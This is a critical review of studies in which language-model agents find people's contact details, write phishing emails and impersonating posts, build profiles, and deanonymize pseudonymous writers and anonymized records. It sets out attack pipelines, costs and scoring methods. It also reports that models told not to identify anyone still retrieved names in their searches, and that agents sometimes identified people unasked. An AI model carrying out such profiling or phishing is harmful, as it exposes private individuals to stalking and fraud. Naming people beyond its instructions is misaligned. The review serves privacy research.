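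With search alone, the models did much worse on phone numbers and offices. The search service returned only snippets, the short automatic excerpts under each result, and these often mixed up the details of several professors. A staff directory lists many people on one page, so a short excerpt can easily put one person's name next to another's number. This weakness comes from the particular search service as much as from search in general. An assistant that opens the pages it finds would not have it, because it can see which number belongs to whom.

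The paper's abstract describes the 95.9% as precision, but it is closer to recall over several attempts. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched what was online. Someone who received five different phone numbers for one professor would still have to work out which was right.

Without tools, Claude listed 1,384 professors. Of these, 795 were correct, and the other 43% were wrong. With navigation, it found only 612, but the list was far more reliable. It also missed at least 183 professors whom it could name from memory. Map tools had a similarly mixed effect on the easy photographs.

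Without tools, GPT-4o could almost never name a professor's current students. The researchers picked 50 professors at random from those whose web pages the agent had already found, asked for the names of their current students, and checked the answers against the lists on the professors' sites. GPT-4o made up plausible names instead of abstaining, and about 99.8% of the names were wrong. Few students have published enough for a model to learn who supervises them, and the members of a research group change every year.

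With search alone, the models found more of the real students but also listed more wrong names. GPT-4o listed about 4.6 names for each real student, up from about 3.5 without tools, and Claude listed about nine, up from about 1.5. These figures are recall divided by precision. The search snippets evidently gave the models some names but not enough information to tell who belonged to which group.

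Navigation solved the problem because the full list was usually a click or two from the professor's home page. GPT-4o followed links even when the label didn't mention students. Claude tended to stop when a link was unclear, and it got no list for 10% of the professors. The 99% therefore measures how well a model can find and copy a published list, and it would not apply to students whose groups publish none. Still, an assessor who tested search but not navigation would have concluded that GPT-4o could name hardly any students.

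### Posts in a professor's name

For the second task, the models wrote posts in the names of 50 professors. Each post argued either that people should do research on AI or that language models are highly secure against misuse. Three language models then voted on whether the professor had really written it. On a sample of 270 posts, their verdicts matched those of human reviewers more than 90% of the time.

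Web access made the posts more convincing, and going from no tools to search usually helped more than going from search to navigation. When the judges compared pairs of GPT-4o's posts on the first claim, they preferred the post written with search in 72% of cases and the one written without tools in 12%. They preferred navigation to search by only 56% to 40%. A few facts about someone's research may be enough for a post, and a search snippet can supply those even if it gets the phone number wrong.

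The claim a post made affected whether it passed as genuine about as much as the model's tools did. Without tools, 75.5% of GPT-4o's posts recommending AI research passed, slightly more than the 73.5% of its posts on the security of language models that passed when it had full navigation. The judges doubted that a computer science professor would make the claim about security, however many personal details the post contained.

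These percentages probably overstate what the web adds. The researchers told the judges that they could use personal information about the professor, because without this hint the judges favoured the more polished text. Posts with more personal facts were therefore likely to score better. The comparison also included no real posts by the professors, so it is unclear how often the judges would have accepted one.

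### What people said they would click

The phishing results are weaker than the abstract suggests. Kim and colleagues recruited 60 people, 55% of them academics, and had the models write seven emails for each person, starting from the person's email address. The participants read the emails in an online survey and said what they would do if they received them. The researchers left navigation out of this test because it had done about as well as search in two pilot studies.

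The abstract states that the agents boosted the click rate "by 46.67%", while the body of the paper states that up to 46.67% of participants clicked. The results table supports the second wording, since 28 of 60 people said they would click on one type of email, which Claude wrote with search and which appeared to come from an organization other than the recipient's. The study had no version of that email written without search, so the result cannot show how much search added to the click rate.

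Only two pairs of emails allow that comparison. With search, the share who would click rose from 21.67% to 26.67% for Claude (three more people) and from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o (six more). A reply can also be useful to a fraudster. If replies count too, the total rises from 19 people to 20 for Claude and from 7 to 16 for GPT-4o. With so few participants, the study gives some evidence that search helped GPT-4o and almost none that it helped Claude.

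How much a search could find depended on the recipient. At most 12.1% of academics said that an email contained nothing accurate about them, compared with up to 40.7% of people in other jobs, even for emails written with search. Universities publish staff pages with research interests and current projects, while many employers publish nothing similar.

Stated clicks are also hard to interpret. For each model's emails written with search, about 13% of participants said they would click even though they were unsure about the email or thought it was phishing. Some may have been curious, and some may have answered carelessly because nothing was at stake. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has the same limitation because its participants were rating emails. They found emails written from public social media data more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples, but people who find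 an email convincing may still not click.

### Profiles from a name and an affiliation

Kim and colleagues put the cost of collecting one person's details at 2.2 cents and nine seconds, but they measured this with search alone. Reading whole pages takes more time and money. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured a more thorough search, in which an agent builds a full profile of someone from a name and an affiliation. They sort what it can find into three tiers:

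- *Direct information* is stated somewhere in plain words, such as an email address or a link to a profile. An ordinary search engine can find it.
- *Inferred information* follows from a single source that does not state it. Their example is the hook-turn comment from Staab and colleagues.
- *Aggregated information* appears only when someone combines several sources. For one volunteer, the agent combined dated posts from cafés, weekend posts from a second city and visits to expensive restaurants. From these it worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of income, which the volunteer confirmed.

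In a survey of 60 people, each tier seemed more invasive than the one before. The tiers roughly match the possible units of analysis. A model alone can make the second kind of inference if given the text, but the third kind requires a way to gather the pieces of information.

The main test covered 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. People then checked every fact by hand.

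| | Facts per person | Correct | Time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 s | 10% |
| GPT-4o, search | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 s | 0% |
| GPT-4o, search and longer reasoning | 9.2 | 92.4% | 4 min 38 s | 0% |
| GPT-4o in the profiling agent | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 min 15 s | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 3.3 | 6.7% | 24 s | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search and longer reasoning | 16.9 | 3.8% | 37 s | 0% |
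| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the profiling agent | 95.9 | 93.1% | 20 min 57 s | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 in the profiling agent | 100.7 | 79.2% | 13 min 30 s | 3% |
| Human analysts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 min 14 s | – |

Without search, the models had almost no information about these people, although all were published researchers. Search and longer reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 92.4%. The agent found more than seven times as many facts at the same accuracy.

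Gemini's results show how misleading it can be to test a single product. In its ordinary web version with search, under 4% of its facts were correct. When the same model ran in the agent, which had it search and read over several rounds and checked each page against the information it already had, 93.1% were correct. The agent also used its own search tool, so part of the difference may come from better search results.

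In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but no single run in the main test clearly achieves all three. Gemini was accurate and cost less than $3, but took almost 21 minutes, longer than the human analysts needed. GPT-4o was accurate and fast but refused in 30% of cases. The best support for the claim comes from a second study of 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, in which GPT-4.1 took about six minutes per person and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of the facts, but they give no price for those runs. Only 79.2% of GPT-4.1's facts about the researchers were right, which makes its higher score with the volunteers a little strange. The volunteers may have judged more leniently than the trained checkers.

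The comparison with people also needs care. The "human experts" were three computer science PhD students, and a professional investigator might well have done better. The students used about as many web pages as the Gemini agent (14.6 per person, against 12.8) but recorded about one fact per page, while the agent recorded seven or eight. The agent's lead therefore seems to come more from recording everything on a page, which people rarely bother to do, than from finding pages the students missed.

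Many of the extra facts would also be of little use for targeting. The agent mostly found people's accomplishments and online accounts. With Gemini, 99% of the facts about accomplishments were correct, compared with 83% for location and 80% for contact details. Survey respondents rated accomplishments among the least sensitive categories, at 3.1 out of 7, and location and contact details among the most sensitive, at 6.9 and 6.8. So the agent was least reliable on some of the facts that matter most, but addresses that are correct about 80% of the time are still dangerous.

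### Trials that counted real clicks

Since 2025, several studies have sent AI-written phishing emails to real inboxes and counted the clicks. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email among 101 volunteers. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails tailored by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with human help. The automated system, which used GPT-4o to search the web, built accurate profiles in 88% of cases.

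That is good evidence that automation can match experts, at least under these conditions, but each group had only about 25 people. The volunteers had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online, and they were expecting marketing emails. None of the four groups received AI-written emails without the web research, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the search from the effect of the writing. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) recorded real clicks by older people on AI-written emails, but it also did not test what web research adds.

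A much larger trial comes closer to doing so. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its regular security training. They found public information for 4,010 of the addresses. Most of these people received an email that small, locally run models had tailored using up to five web pages, and 100 received one that a researcher had tailored by hand. Everyone else, including 600 people with public information, received one of two generic emails.

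The reported click rates were 10.0% for emails tailored by the models, 24.2% for those tailored by hand, and 3.7% and 4.1% for the generic ones. The paper reports that tailoring multiplied the click rate by 2.74, a figure that appears to include the emails tailored by hand. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), a press release from the institute where two of the researchers work, gives the figure as 2.4.

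Both ratios compare different kinds of people. Most recipients of generic emails had no public information, and those recipients clicked less often than the ones who had some. Among people with public information, 330 of the 3,177 who received an email tailored by the models clicked (10.4%), compared with 32 of the 547 who received a generic one (5.9%), so tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. Because the generic group produced only 32 clicks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5.

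Even this may not be due only to personal information. The generic emails were a password warning and a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly invitations to conferences, seminars and collaborations. Some people may have clicked because they were interested in a conference, whether or not the email mentioned their research. To rule this out, the trial would have needed a group that received the same kinds of invitation without the personal details.

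More information about a person did not make the emails work better. People with short and medium-length profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the tailored emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3%, little more than their 5.5% rate for generic emails. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, which made the emails less specific. But the median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email fell only from 18% to 17%, which seems too little to halve the click rate. People with long public profiles may receive so many invitations that they ignore them.

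*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis on a simulated attack at a professional services firm, reports a similar result. AI-tailored emails did better than earlier generic ones, but emails tailored to the organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. An attacker may therefore gain little from a detailed profile of the recipient once the email fits their workplace.

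The researcher who wrote emails by hand, a phishing specialist, used the same information and list of invented senders as the models and spent seven minutes on each person. More than twice as many recipients clicked in these emails as in the models' emails. In this trial, the models' writing and judgement therefore limited the attack more than their access to the web did. A stronger model with the same five pages might do considerably better, and in Heiding's trial the larger commercial models matched human experts.

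This would not matter much to a fraudster, because the small models were cheap. Each email took 45 seconds to produce and cost about three cents, so at a click rate of 10.4% each click cost about 29 cents. Click rates might be higher elsewhere, because the university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also arranged for the university's spam filter to let all their emails through, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they tested it on.

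## Identifying the authors of pseudonymous posts

The contact-detail and phishing experiments all started from a name, an email address or an employer. People who post under a pseudonym withhold these details, so a searcher has to identify them from what they wrote. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed study of whether language models can do this. In its first part, an agent searched the open web for the person behind a set of posts. In the second, the researchers replaced the web with a fixed collection of profiles to measure each stage of the process.

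### Known answers without unmasking anyone

Deanonymization is hard to test on truly anonymous accounts because nobody can tell whether a proposed name is right, and a correct name may harm the account's owner. Lermen and colleagues therefore began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their forum biographies. A language model summarized each person's posts, then removed details that would lead straight to that person through a search engine, such as names, personal websites, usernames and code repositories. It also replaced the names of unusual projects with general descriptions. It kept universities, hobbies and colleagues' names because searching for those finds an institution or somebody else. The agent then had to identify the person from the edited summary.

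This makes the answers checkable, but it also makes the test easier than a real case. People who link to their LinkedIn page have little reason to be careful about what else they post, whereas someone in hiding might never mention an employer. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The original accounts also stayed online with their links in place, and the researchers do not mention blocking them. An agent that found one could have read the owner's name in the biography, which a real pseudonymous account would not include.

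### What the agent found on the open web

| | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Career discussions on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

(The published counts for Hacker News add up to 337, one short.)

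Each attempt on a profile cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name on Hacker News cost roughly $1.50 to $6. That is very little compared with the cost of hours of an investigator's time, but far more than the three cents per email in the German phishing trial. At these prices, the method suits a stalker better than a mass fraudster.

The Reddit results were weaker. The academics had usernames that revealed their real names. The researchers removed those names but left in the academics' research interests and institutions. More than a quarter of the names the agent gave for them were wrong. With only 25 people in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. In the career discussions, the agent usually named nobody. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of these users wrote about software engineering in general terms, which left little to search for once the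 direct identifiers were gone. How much someone reveals therefore seems to matter a great deal, even with the same agent and search engine.

None of these experiments included a run without search, so it is unclear how much of the 67% is due to the model and how much to the web. Lermen and colleagues also point out that a commercial search engine is opaque and may use language-model techniques of its own to match a vague description to the right page. Some of the agent's apparent skill could come from the engine.

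### Redacted interviews with scientists

The last row of the table comes from people who had not published their identities with their words. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. This makes the interviews a more realistic test than the edited forum profiles, but there is no list of correct answers.

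Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, was the first to attempt this. A model picked out 24 scientists who had talked about published work in interviews, and an agent then searched for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared each of those interviews with the proposed publication and accepted six matches. The project described in the seventh interview was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

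Finding a publication does not always identify the speaker. A doctoral thesis has one author, but a paper with six authors leaves six candidates, and telling them apart takes another 2.6 bits of information. Li says only that some of the matches pointed to a single person.

Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the terms of consent on the dataset's page.

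Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two because details in the interviews contradicted the match. They judge that they found 50% more people than Li did, but add that nobody can fully verify either result. Checking by hand is weak evidence here because the checker sees the same matching details that led the agent to propose the person, and someone else in the same narrow field might match on most of them too. Finding no contradiction therefore doesn't prove that the candidate gave the interview.

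CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports Lermen's result as nine of 125 people, or 7% of all the scientists in the dataset. The 27% in the table covers only those who had discussed their past research.

Li's research group later extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) judged 53 of them identifiable, including cases that pointed only to a small group, such as one paper's coauthors. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a stricter test, accepting a name only if the agent identified the same person in at least three of four runs. That left 43 interviews, or 3.4%. On the first run, the agent had given a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of those it had only found Anthropic's dataset. Of the 72 interviews that led to a person's name on the first run or a rerun, 42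 passed the repeat test. Someone who ran the agent once could not have told which names would pass. Even agreement across runs isn't proof, since the same misleading web page can produce the same wrong name every time.

Removing names more thoroughly does not solve the problem. When Li's group ran standard redaction software on the 53 identifiable interviews, three models with web search still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the speakers. The software looks for names, dates and similar items, but scientists are usually identifiable from an ordinary description of an unusual project.

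### Four stages, measured separately

Lermen and colleagues ran an experiment without web search to see which part of the process was responsible for the identifications. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, again after removing direct identifiers from the accounts. The search ran from a known person to an unknown account, as it would for an employer or a stalker who wants to know what someone writes under a pseudonym. The search had four stages.

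1. *Extract.* A language model condensed what each person had written or listed about themselves into a short biography.
2. *Search.* Software turned each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every LinkedIn profile, it returned the 100 forum accounts with the closest lists.
3. *Reason.* A fairly cheap model read the 100 biographies and picked the best match or none. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen pair more carefully.
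4. *Calibrate.* GPT-5.2 stated its confidence in the match, and the researchers discarded answers below a threshold.

The researchers had collected every profile beforehand, so their work leaves out retrieving evidence, one of the five steps from inference to target. The table shows recall at thresholds set for 90%, 98% or 99% precision. The older method in the first row adapts the attack on the Netflix film ratings and compares people on 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

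| | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, reasoning over the search results raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%. The experiment doesn't support attributing nine-tenths of that recall to the model and one-tenth to retrieval.

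Search did most of the narrowing. Cutting 89,000 accounts to 100 supplies 9.8 bits of information, and picking one of those 100 supplies 6.6. No run used reasoning without search, presumably because having a model read 89,000 biographies for each of 987 people would have cost far too much. Reasoning could only succeed when search had put the right account on the shortlist, so their contributions multiply and the result can't be split into a share for each. Search also used language models, which wrote the biographies and produced the embeddings.

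The gain from reasoning also depends heavily on the precision threshold. Reasoning doubled recall at 90% precision and tripled it at 98%. At 99%, search alone had a recall of 4.4%, or about 43 people. That is roughly how many it identified before its first mistake, since one wrong answer among 44 would lower precision to 97.7%. The 45.1% recall with reasoning is not very stable either. Elsewhere in the paper, it is 33.0% for the same precision and number of accounts. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but at 99% precision a few wrong answers can change recall substantially.

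Part of the gain came from better decisions about when to abstain from naming an account. For search alone, the researchers measured confidence by the gap between the closest and second-closest accounts. The reasoning stage used GPT-5.2's judgement instead, so it improved both the choice of account and the confidence score.

Another experiment in the paper separates the two. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories into earlier and later halves, with a year's gap between them, and tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right ones among 10,000 later halves. They first used search alone, then had a model choose from the 15 closest candidates, and finally had a model rank all the proposed matches by comparing them in pairs.

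| | 90% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With a model choosing the match | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With a model also ranking the matches | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Choosing added 4 to 10 percentage points and ranking added 18 to 20. Search alone had already put the right account first for about 60% of people, but its similarity scores were little help in telling which matches were correct. In this experiment, the model helped most by sorting reliable matches from unreliable ones.

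A larger candidate pool makes the task harder, though not by much. On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of accounts when search was combined with reasoning, and by 14 points with search alone. Lermen and colleagues extend this trend to 100 million accounts and estimate 27% recall, but that pool is more than a thousand times the size of the largest they tested.

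The amount of text matters more. A third experiment matched people's comments in Reddit's main film forum to their comments in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Both Reddit experiments linked two sets of comments to each other but produced no real names.

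### The same models with search switched off

Wen and Li made the comparison that the open-web experiment lacked. They took 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, collected facts from the websites these people had linked to, and had a model write an invented interview with each of them about using AI at work. They therefore knew who each interview was meant to represent. They then ran four models with and without web search, excluding the original Reddit forum's pages from the search results.

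Search improved both precision and recall for all four models. Without it, three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) identified 15% to 28% of the people from memory, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. With search, the five best setups identified 47% to 48%, and two of those setups used open-weight models from this group, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Wen and Li estimate that these two models would still make roughly half of their successful identifications if retrieval were blocked.

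The search logs show that Kimi K3 searched for the correct name before it had appeared in any result in 22.4% of the interviews, and only after it had appeared in another 19.1%. When Wen and Li reran both groups without search, the model got 81% of the first group right and 25% of the second. So in the first group search mostly confirmed names the model could already infer, while in the second it usually supplied the name.

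An attacker also benefits when search confirms a model's guesses. Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 12.3% of the interviews without search and 39.4% with it, at nearly the same precision. The result for DeepSeek-V4 Flash is more worrying, because the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% with search to 55% without it. An assessor who turned off search for that model would find fewer correct names, but also many wrong ones stated with great confidence.

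When the right name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time. But even in the best setup, the name appeared for only 53.3% of the interviews, so Wen and Li conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Lermen's closed experiment gives the opposite impression because every target was in the pool and each search returned 100 candidates. On the open web, an agent may never come across the right person.

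These percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary forum users. Many of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers and company founders with something to promote, and the interviews contained facts they had chosen to publish on their websites. Blocking the Reddit pages during the search also did not remove them from the models' training data. Within this group, the models' confident answers correctly named about half of the professors, on average, but only 6% of the actors, who share film credits with many colleagues.

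Search may soon matter less for identifying some writers. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments without tools. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, found 17%. A username is often not a real name, so a searcher may still need the web to link it to a person.

The same tests weaken an argument in Lermen's paper. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but they argue that memory alone can't explain their results, since more reasoning improved them. More reasoning also helps a model recall its training data. On accounts that Fable 5.2 described as slightly familiar, its accuracy without tools rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at the highest. Memory may therefore explain more of the Hacker News results than Lermen and colleagues allow, though they doubt that the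 training data also included the LinkedIn profiles.

Wen and Li also tested the effect of developers telling a model not to identify anyone. On a sample of 143 interviews, this instruction cut average accuracy across twelve setups from 75.1% to 21.6%. Yet in 37% of the cases where a model then named nobody, its searches had already returned the person's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under the instruction, but it retrieved the name in 62% of the interviews. Its final answers alone would make it look safe, but anyone who could read its search log would have those names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents also sometimes identify people when nobody has asked them to.

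### When most people cannot be found

All 338 Hacker News users had a public identity that an agent could in principle find. Many real pseudonymous accounts can't be linked to a public identity, but an agent may still name someone. This lowers precision even if the agent is just as capable.

The following calculation is illustrative and is not a result of the study. It uses the Hacker News rates for findable people, 67% correctly named and 7.4% wrongly named. The added assumption is that the agent also gives a wrong name for 7.4% of the people who cannot be found.

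| Share of people who can be found | Right names per 1,000 accounts | Wrong names per 1,000 accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 669 | 74 | 90% |
| Half | 334 | 74 | 82% |
| One in ten | 67 | 74 | 47% |
| One in a hundred | 7 | 74 | 8% |

If one person in ten can be found, precision falls from 90% to about 47%, so a name the agent gives is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

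The result depends on the assumed 7.4% rate of wrong guesses. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than on the ones they tested, but that may be too optimistic. Of the 111 Hacker News users whom the agent failed to identify, it named the wrong person for 25, or 23%. If people who cannot be found resemble that group, precision would be about 24% when one person in ten can be found. But vague posts may make an agent more cautious. In the career discussions, it named the wrong person for one of the 27 users it failed to identify, and at that rate precision would be about 62%.

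The paper has its own analysis of this problem, based on the split Reddit histories. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 people whose later half was missing from the pool and used the formula

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

where π is the share of people who can be found, *R* is recall, *M* is the rate of wrong answers for people who can be found, and *F* is the rate of answers of any kind for people who cannot. The illustration keeps the agent's threshold fixed and lets precision fall. Lermen and colleagues instead raise the threshold to hold precision at 90%, and see how much recall is left. They report that recall levels off at about 9%, even if only one person in 10,000 can be found, and conclude that an attacker could still confidently identify some of the few who are exposed.

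The general point is sound, since a searcher who can wait for confident answers does not have to accept 47% precision. But the experiment was too small to support the figure for one in 10,000. At that rate, 100 people in a million could be found, and 9% recall would mean nine correct answers. Precision of 90% then allows one wrong answer among the other 999,900 people. The test included only 5,000 people who could not be found, too few to measure an error rate that low. The 9% must come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 received an answer, and a true error rate of up to about 0.06% could produce that result by chance. At 0.06%, a million accounts would yield about 600 wrong answers along with the nine correct ones.

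CyberScoop notes that the people the study identified were not trying to protect their privacy, which made them easier test cases. Peter Bentley, one of the outside experts quoted by Firstpost, is concerned about wrong identifications and expects that "people are going to be accused of things they haven't done." Wen and Li's results give this some support. When an agent had the right name in its search results but chose a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

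Daniel Paleka, one of Lermen's co-authors, told CyberScoop that anyone whose safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them should consider that protection broken. His warning is most convincing when the searcher has a single target. A stalker who already knows the victim can often tell whether the agent has found the victim's account, and loses little if it hasn't. In mass screening, nobody checks most of the names. If a government ran the Hacker News agent on 100,000 accounts that criticize it, and one owner in ten could be found, it would get about 6,700 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones at the illustration's rates.

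## Putting names to anonymized records

A model can read forum posts for clues, but many other records are mostly numbers, such as film ratings, purchases or phone coordinates. Companies often release or sell these records after replacing each name with a code. Someone who wants to recover the names may already have a second file that covers some of the same people, in which case a model only has to match the two. Otherwise the model has to find matching evidence on the open web. Ko and colleagues tested both situations, and a Swiss team tested the second with location data.

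| Test | What the model received | Open web | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix ratings | 1,000 anonymous records and a few of one person's ratings | No | The right record number |
| InferLink | Two small tables with one person in common | No | The right pair of rows |
| AOL searches | One person's search history | Yes | A name that fitted public evidence |
| Location traces | Three weeks of coordinates for one phone | Yes | The person's real name |

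### The Netflix attack of 2008

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with numbers in place of their names, and offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. Netflix said on its website that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record.

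Their method gives each record *r* a score for how well it fits what the searcher knows:

score(*r*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *sᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = 1 / log *nᵢ*

The sum runs over the films that the searcher knows about. For each film *i*, *sᵢ* measures how closely the rating and date in the record agree with the searcher's information, and *nᵢ* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. If the gap between the two best scores is less than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, the method reports no match. This matters because Netflix had released records for only about one subscriber in eight, so the right record was often missing. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the method again, it usually reported no match.

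The method singled out 99% of records using eight film ratings, two of them wrong, with dates that could be off by 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. For the remaining 32%, the two ratings left only about three bits missing, equivalent to choosing among eight people.

All of this produces only a record number. To put a name to it, the searcher must either already know whose ratings the clues are, perhaps from a conversation at work, or find ratings that someone has published under their own name. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried the second route with the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they compared only a few dozen users and found two strong matches. In the stronger one, the best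 record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up, while for nearly all the other users the gap was at most two. They call this a proof of concept and say it doesn't show what share of IMDb users could be identified. The well-known 99% figure therefore describes only the matching step, and there is no comparable figure for finding the outside ratings.

### The same attack with agents

Ko and colleagues repeated the matching step with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They drew 1,000 Netflix users at random and gave an agent all of their records, plus a few ratings copied from one user's record. They moved the date of each copied rating by up to three weeks and, half of the time, changed the rating by one star. The agents could read files and run code but could not use the web. The researchers told them in plain language to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns. The table shows how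 often each method picked the right record, with the agents' results averaged over three samples of users.

| Films known | Classical method, 14-day date tolerance | Classical method, 21-day date tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

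With four or more films, the methods performed similarly. With two films, GPT-5 did much better than the classical method and Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, though Claude's result varied widely (±19 points). Ko and colleagues examined failed runs and found that Claude often didn't choose among several remaining candidates. GPT-5 more consistently used weak evidence, such as how close the dates were, to choose one.

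The paper's abstract compares GPT-5's 79.2% with the classical method's 56.0%, but 60.2% is the fairer baseline because the researchers had moved dates by up to 21 days, and a 14-day tolerance rejects about a third of the correct dates. The classical method also abstains when two records score almost equally, and every abstention counted as a failure because the right record was always in the pool. Part of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from guessing when the classical method would abstain. Ko and colleagues don't report how often each method picked a wrong record, so neither method's precision is known.

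The 79.2% result is not directly comparable with the 68% from 2008. Picking out one record in the new test's pool of 1,000 takes 10 bits of information, compared with 19 in the 2008 test, but the new test's clues were much less accurate. The abstract describes the result as reconstructing "79.2% of identities", although a correct answer was only the number of an anonymous record.

The more important change is probably the skill required. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design and tune a scoring rule, whereas the agents worked from a general description of the task. The 2008 paper is probably in the models' training data, so they may have recalled its method instead of inventing one, but this makes no difference to someone who wants a match. The agents also depended on code and a suitable file. An average Netflix record has about 200 ratings, so the pool contained roughly 200,000 ratings, which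 a model could hardly compare by reading alone. The test included no run without code, so it doesn't show how much the code contributed.

A company might try to protect people by adding errors to data before releasing it. Netflix said it had done so, but Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances and found that Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings in one and 5 of 229 in the other. Larger changes would have made the data less useful for the contest. Errors have also only partly protected people against newer agents. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in their invented interviews with plausible false ones, the agents' average accuracy fell by more than half, to 34.2%. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription mistakes and kept the right candidate.

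### Ten names from AOL's search logs

To support research, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users in August 2006, replacing each name with a number. Reporters soon traced one number to a woman by checking her searches against phone listings. AOL withdrew the file within days, but copies still circulate.

A search history has no second file to match it against, so Ko and colleagues gave the histories to an agent that used Google's Gemini and could browse the web. They kept long histories that contained signs of the searcher's location and removed those in which people appeared to have searched for their own names. They then picked 40 of the remaining histories in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests recurred. The agent had to propose a specific person for each history, and the researchers checked the proposals by hand against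 public evidence and accepted ten.

Ko and colleagues report this result as a count rather than a 25% success rate because nobody knows how many of the histories could be linked to a person at all. They also chose the 40 histories for clues that make identification easier, so an ordinary user's searches would presumably reveal less. The size of the group they chose from is unclear too. They give it as about 1.6 million histories, which can't be a number of people if AOL's file covered only 650,000.

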